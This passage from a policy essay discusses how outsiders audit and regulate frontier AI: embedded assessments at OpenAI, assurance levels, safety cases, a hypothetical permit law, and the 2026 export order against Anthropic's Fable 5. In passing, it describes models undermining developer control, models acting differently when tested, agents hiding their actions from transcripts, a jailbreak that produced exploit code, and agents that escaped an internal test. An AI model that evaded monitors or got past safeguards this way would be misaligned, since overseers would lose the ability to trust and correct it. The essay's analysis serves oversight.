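METR has also assessed companies rather than single products, so its review could include models that a company did not plan to sell. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies again approved which private facts METR could publish.

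### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four participants: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team would look for models trying to undermine OpenAI's control over them during training, testing and everyday use by staff. This could provide some of the evidence that Apollo could not get in its three days with Astra.

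Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot from early December. Its staff would examine OpenAI's alignment tests, a large number of old transcripts, documents from its safety cases and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI must approve the people whom Transluce sends, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
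- OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may say if these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

Transluce itself said this was not "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

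Von Arx's criticism is strong. Safety case documents show which argument the company settled on, but a warning that a manager ignored is more likely to be in a message between colleagues. Employees who have to speak through an approved channel may also withhold such a warning. The pilots are still more useful than a test of the finished product, because an assessor who sees old transcripts can ask why some results never reached the safety case.

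### Four levels of assurance

The public could easily mistake a three-day test for a thorough audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors state how much confidence their work deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, the highest, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company.

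By this standard, the Transluce pilot probably falls between the first two levels. It covers private tests and records, but only those about alignment, and OpenAI decides how far the assessors may go. A full audit would also cover misuse, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would monitor the parts that change fastest.

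To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It recommends an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the accounting board that Congress created after Enron. It also urges exploring new ways to pay auditors, though it does not require the central fee pool that the Gujarat experiment used. Many of the contributors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They therefore have an interest in demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what current audits miss.

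Private auditors may not be enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, argues that companies can design their own safety practices if government bodies can verify the companies' claims. It says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

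In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the work had missed key dangers, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". Nuclear regulation has had similar failures. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident.

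Defenders of safety cases reply that a company can fool itself in any kind of document, and that writing out the argument lets a critic see which step is weak. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method. He recommended shorter documents and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would think about danger first. A developer can also have another team attack the argument. Anthropic did this with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and published the internal criticism along with METR's. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with both reviews.

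METR's later work for Anthropic supports this reply. Because Anthropic had written down the scenarios it considered, METR could point out that it had overlooked a gradual speed-up in research. But critics need time as well as access, and their criticism has to arrive while managers can still change the decision. Anthropic wrote that more time might have resolved some of its disagreements with the reviewers, but it published without waiting. If a model is already on sale when the review appears, even a severe criticism may only lead to a better document next time.

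### What no outsider can yet verify

An auditor can check the records a company provides, but cannot yet be sure that the company has provided them all. The company might have run a test with damaging results on computers the auditor doesn't know about, or trained a model it never mentioned. METR could check its transcripts against the message board because the agents happened to leave a second record, but most tests leave no such record outside the developer's control.

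An outsider cannot confirm which model answers customers' questions. A digital fingerprint identifies a file, but the company could be running a different file in the data centre that receives the questions. Special hardware might one day certify what a processor is running, though the auditor would have to trust the hardware and check that every customer's request went through it.

Researchers also cannot show by testing alone that a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching. They can make tests more realistic and study records of everyday use, but very rare misbehaviour may not appear in either.

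Records of what an agent did may become less reliable as models improve. METR searched for agents that had hidden large parts of what they did and found none. It thought it would have seen some partly successful attempts if any agent had managed this, but acknowledged that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

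## How could a permit system for frontier AI apply these lessons?

An official deciding on a permit for a frontier model would have the same gaps in the evidence as METR did, but would still have to make a decision. The US government has already made a decision of this kind without a permit law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, and it let them return less than three weeks later.

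### Fable 5 withdrawn and restored

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern.

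The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials thought the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic disagreed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told Fox that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and just asked Anthropic to pull Fable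 within 90 minutes.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, at least eight, could produce the same exploit code. An independent tester could probably have checked this within days by giving those models the same task. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable did not keep that code from anyone. Officials could still have feared that the same trick would unlock something worse. But the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out at the time, so outsiders could not judge them.

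Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to limit access to an AI model before. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

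On June 26 Commerce let Mythos return to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes.

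Anthropic also wrote that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old ones, it is hard to see why Fable had to go offline. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that the administration did not explain why it lifted the controls.

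The order seems to have influenced other developers. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It then waited for the administration's approval before launching the model broadly in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give such decisions a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive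 and would set no binding federal safety standards.

### From filing to review after release

Suppose Congress passes a permit law, and a developer applies under it to release another model that might help criminals attack hospital networks.

The developer files on March 1, thirty days before it hopes to launch. Its chief executive signs a list of every material test, including those with bad results and those the company abandoned. The list includes five versions of a test on a copy of a hospital network. The model never broke in during the first four, but in the fifth, engineers gave it better tools and it broke in 6 times out of 20. The developer therefore has to argue that its filters would stop a criminal from using the model this way.

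The antidepressant studies are a good argument for such a list, because most of the failures never appeared in journals as failures. But drug trials are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies need the FDA's permission to study a new drug, and that hospitals and funding agencies often know about the trials too. The permit office would have to check an AI developer's list of tests against its computing records, and could still miss a short test.

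The law also has to define which tests are material. If a developer lists 40,000 routine tests, officials may overlook the one that matters, just as Guidant's scattered reports of short circuits were easy to miss.

On March 12 an engineer finds a way to word requests that gets past the filters about one time in ten. Magellan similarly discovered a fault in its test for lead during the FDA's review. The permit law therefore gives the developer five working days to report the discovery, and the chief executive must sign the application again just before the decision.

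This duty to correct should transfer well to AI, as long as the office doesn't receive a report about every trivial jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that might set the threshold for reporting. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A developer has a reason to give its own problems low scores, so the reviewer should see the low-scoring ones too.

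The office picks the reviewer at random from a list of qualified groups and pays it from a fund to which all applicants contribute. Both measures were among the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Gujarat had plenty of audit firms, but few groups can test a frontier model properly, and some of them already work with the developers. Once the office has excluded every group with a conflict of interest, only one may be left.

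The reviewer repeats the hospital test 300 times with the filters on, and the model fails every time, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 1%. The reviewer also re-tests a random 11 of the application's 55 less important claims. If three of the 55 are false and a re-test always exposes a false claim, the reviewer has about a 50% chance of catching at least one.

Re-tests are easier for AI than for factory smoke in one respect, because the reviewer can run the same model again. But a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well for both the developer and the reviewer. Matching results are then good evidence that the developer reported its test honestly, but weaker evidence that the model is safe.

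On March 30 the office compares the results with a standard written by the government, rather than with the developer's own framework as under SB 53. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding government standards.

The office allows the developer to release the model to hospitals and security companies immediately, and to everyone in June if nothing goes wrong. It publishes its reasons, including the 6 successes in 20, but leaves out the tools and the wording that got past the filters. An AI regulator would probably have to redact more than the FDA does. Investors can compare the published reasons with what the company tells them, as Corcept's shareholders did with the FDA's refusal letter.

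The permit also requires new tests whenever the developer makes a major change to the model or its filters. Regulators often fail to enforce such promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An expiry date would help, because the developer would lose the permit if it did not deliver the results.

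In July an engineer from the billing team writes to the office. She has seen messages in which managers agreed to leave a sixth hospital test off the list. In that test the model got into the network even with the filters on. Employees also exposed Endovascular and Theranos. But even if she writes anonymously, managers may guess who she is if only a few people saw the messages. SB 53's special protection would not cover her, because she doesn't work on safety.

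The office checks the computing records, finds the sixth test and suspends the permit. As under the FDA's integrity policy, it also stops reviewing the developer's next model until outsiders have checked the company's other data. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this threat works on drug companies because those companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's trust. That is probably at least as true of AI developers, whose models go out of date within months.

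Suspension works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, as the June order showed. It would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, so the office should be stricter about allowing such a release.

Several of these rules already exist in part. The last column of the table contains inferences from the earlier cases and studies.

| Rule | Closest existing law or bill | What the invented system adds |
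|---|---|---|
| Signed list of material tests | SB 53: published summaries of risk assessments | The signature; bad results and abandoned tests |
| Duty to correct | FRONTIER Act (July text): serious incidents within 72 hours | Bad test results; a second signature |
| Reviewer the applicant does not choose | SAFE AI Act: government evaluators | Random choice among private reviewers; a shared fund |
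| Random re-tests | FRONTIER Act (July text): officials may order a second assessment | Routine checks of a random sample |
| Protected staff reports | SB 53: protection for safety staff | Protection for all staff |
| Published reasons | SB 53: developers publish their own reports | The regulator's reasons for approvals and refusals |
| Suspension for deception | FRONTIER Act (July text): suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension for a false application, without proof of imminent danger |

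### What would the lie have to cost?

Suppose the managers left out the sixth test because fixing the filters would have delayed the launch by a month, and launching a month earlier was worth $500 million. If one in three such lies is discovered, the developer must lose at least $1.5 billion when caught, or lying is profitable on average.

| Penalty | Loss if caught | Average loss per lie |
|---|---|---|
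| One penalty of $1 million | $1 million | $333,000 |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $122 million |
| One month's suspension | $500 million | $167 million |
| Three months' suspension | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

Neither fine would deter the lie, even if detection were certain, because both are smaller than the $500 million gain. If a court also took back that gain, a year of daily penalties would bring the total to $865 million. That would deter the lie only if the chance of detection were at least 58%. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would reach $1.5 billion only for a developer with $50 billion in turnover.

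A three-month suspension is enough if each month off the market costs the developer as much as the early month was worth. A suspended month may cost less, because a model usually faces more competition as it ages. If it costs $250 million, the suspension has to last six months. A suspended month may also cost more, if customers who leave don't come back. The loss has to be larger if it comes later. If the developer expects to pay two years later and discounts future losses by 10% a year, the loss has to be about $1.8 billion.

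Rewards for staff also depend on the size of the fine. At the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, a $1 million penalty would earn the billing engineer at most $300,000, which might not make up for a lost career. A $365 million penalty would earn her at least $36.5 million. Suspension alone would earn her nothing, which is one reason to combine it with a fine.

Suspension also hurts customers. If hospitals use the model to defend their networks, officials may hesitate to suspend it, and a developer that expects this will worry less about being caught. The office could let existing defensive users keep the model and stop everyone else from using it. The developer would then lose less, so the suspension would have to last longer to deter the developer as much.

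### Can officials license a product that keeps changing?

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for effective approval regulation may not yet exist for frontier AI. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. A frontier model changes when its developer trains it further, when a customer adapts it, or when somebody connects it to new tools. It is hard to say which of these changes creates a new product that needs a new permit.

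Frontier AI's risks are also hard to measure. Drug regulators usually know what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how often it will. With AI, it may be impossible to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, and testers tend to look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

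The hypothetical application has the same problem. Its reviewer can say that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time against a copy of one hospital network, but customers will use the model for thousands of other things. The permit office would be more honest if it listed the dangers it had checked instead of calling the model safe, but unforeseen dangers would remain.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that regulators could enforce the rules if many small laboratories could build powerful models, or if developers moved abroad. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might notice an unreported project. Training methods that need less computing power would make such projects harder to notice.

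Carpenter and Ezell stress that their argument is not an "impossibility result". US drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting duties and learn what to test. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from failures is dangerous if an early failure could be catastrophic.

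*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) opposes any requirement for approval before release. Lyons argues that a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security" and that large companies can afford the paperwork much more easily than start-ups. He would rely on developers' own incentives and on lawsuits. He notes that Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public in April, although no law required it to.

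That is a fair example of a company acting responsibly on a danger it found, but it doesn't show what another company would do with a bad result that nobody else knew about. Lawsuits usually come after the harm and depend on documents that the company holds. Lyons' point about start-ups is harder to answer. The July FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers, which would protect small ones from the heaviest costs, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

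### Deadlines, courts and staged release

A slow permit office could do a lot of damage. Frontier models come out every few months, while Sexton notes that the FDA can take years to act. A thirty-day limit would help, but the law must also set a default outcome in case the office misses it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for sending a confusing file, and automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing. The office could instead allow a limited release to vetted users until it decides.

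Political misuse is a more serious worry, and the June order makes it realistic. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. A secret order against a company the government was already fighting will look like punishment, though these facts don't prove that it was, and a different administration might have acted on the same report.

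The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes how an administration could abuse this power before an election by secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and excluding the Democratic National Committee. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. The libertarian Cato Institute also criticised the June order on rule-of-law grounds and called on Congress to create a framework.

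Published findings would make favouritism easier to spot. If the office suspended one company's model over a jailbreak that also worked on a rival's, outsiders could ask why it had treated the two companies differently. The findings would also give a judge something to review. In June, by contrast, the public heard the administration's case largely from Sacks and unnamed officials.

Courts would have to move quickly, since the dispute lasted less than three weeks. The law could require a hearing within a week and let the judge see secret evidence in private. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so court review would probably stop a baseless order more reliably than a merely excessive one.

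Staged release reduces the harm from wrongly approving or wrongly refusing a model. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. They can use a model to fix their systems before criminals have it, and the regulator can see how it behaves in real work. A model may still cause problems among millions of users that did not appear when fifty companies used it. Early access is also a commercial advantage, so the office should publish its criteria for choosing who gets it.

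### CAISI or private verifiers?

Sexton compares two candidates for the reviewer's job, CAISI and the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that the government would license under the FRONTIER Act.

As a government body, CAISI could use classified threat information more easily than an IVO, and developers would not be its customers. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, so a president could interfere with its decisions. A president would have less influence over an IVO. However, the developer would pay the IVO, and Sexton warns that a badly designed system could turn IVOs into rubber stamps.

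CAISI also has a budget of only $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. If each tester costs $500,000 a year, including computing, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 30 people, and $100 million would pay for 200. At that rate, a review by six people over four months, about the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, would cost $1 million, so CAISI could afford about fifteen a year if it did nothing else. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

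Nobody knows what an IVO would cost, because the licensing system doesn't exist yet. An IVO would need people with the same skills as government testers, and could probably pay them more than the government does. Cost should not decide the matter, since a $1 million review is only 0.2% of the value of releasing a month earlier in the hypothetical example, and applicants could pay for it through a fee. The shortage of qualified testers is a bigger obstacle, and splitting them between CAISI and several IVOs could make it worse.

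Sexton also criticises the July FRONTIER Act for not requiring an IVO or the government to decide, before release, whether to block a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then act. The MONITOR Act would require a decision before each release but would also rely on IVOs. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the testing itself.

Using both IVOs and CAISI seems better than using either alone. IVOs could run most of the tests, while CAISI chose which IVO tested each developer, repeated a random sample of the tests and made the final decision. The FDA's accredited outside reviewers are a precedent, but the Government Accountability Office wants stronger policies for auditing them, so CAISI would need enough staff to audit the IVOs.

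### Overseeing the company as well as the model

A permit for each release would miss models that a developer never releases. Carpenter and Ezell note that there is little risk that someone will get hold of a drug that failed its trials and use it for something else. But thieves could copy the weights of an unreleased model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests.

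The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models both before a developer uses them internally and before it releases them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of the developer's research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No test of a finished model could enforce such a limit, because the limit applies to how the developer works.

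Bank supervision is a closer precedent for verifying AI developers' claims than device clearance is. Regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators about each large bank every quarter, according to Carpenter and Ezell. An AI regulator could ask each leading developer for regular figures on its internal models, computing use, safety tests and incidents. Inspectors who knew the company well would have a better chance of noticing that it had left a test out of its report. Identifying the few companies that build frontier models is also easier than deciding when a model has become a new product.

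Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its view of the risks, so the regulator should rotate them. Overseeing the company also does little about customers who modify a model after downloading it. A company's good record does not guarantee that its next model is safe, so the regulator would still need to test individual models.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, so developers will again be hiring their own checkers.
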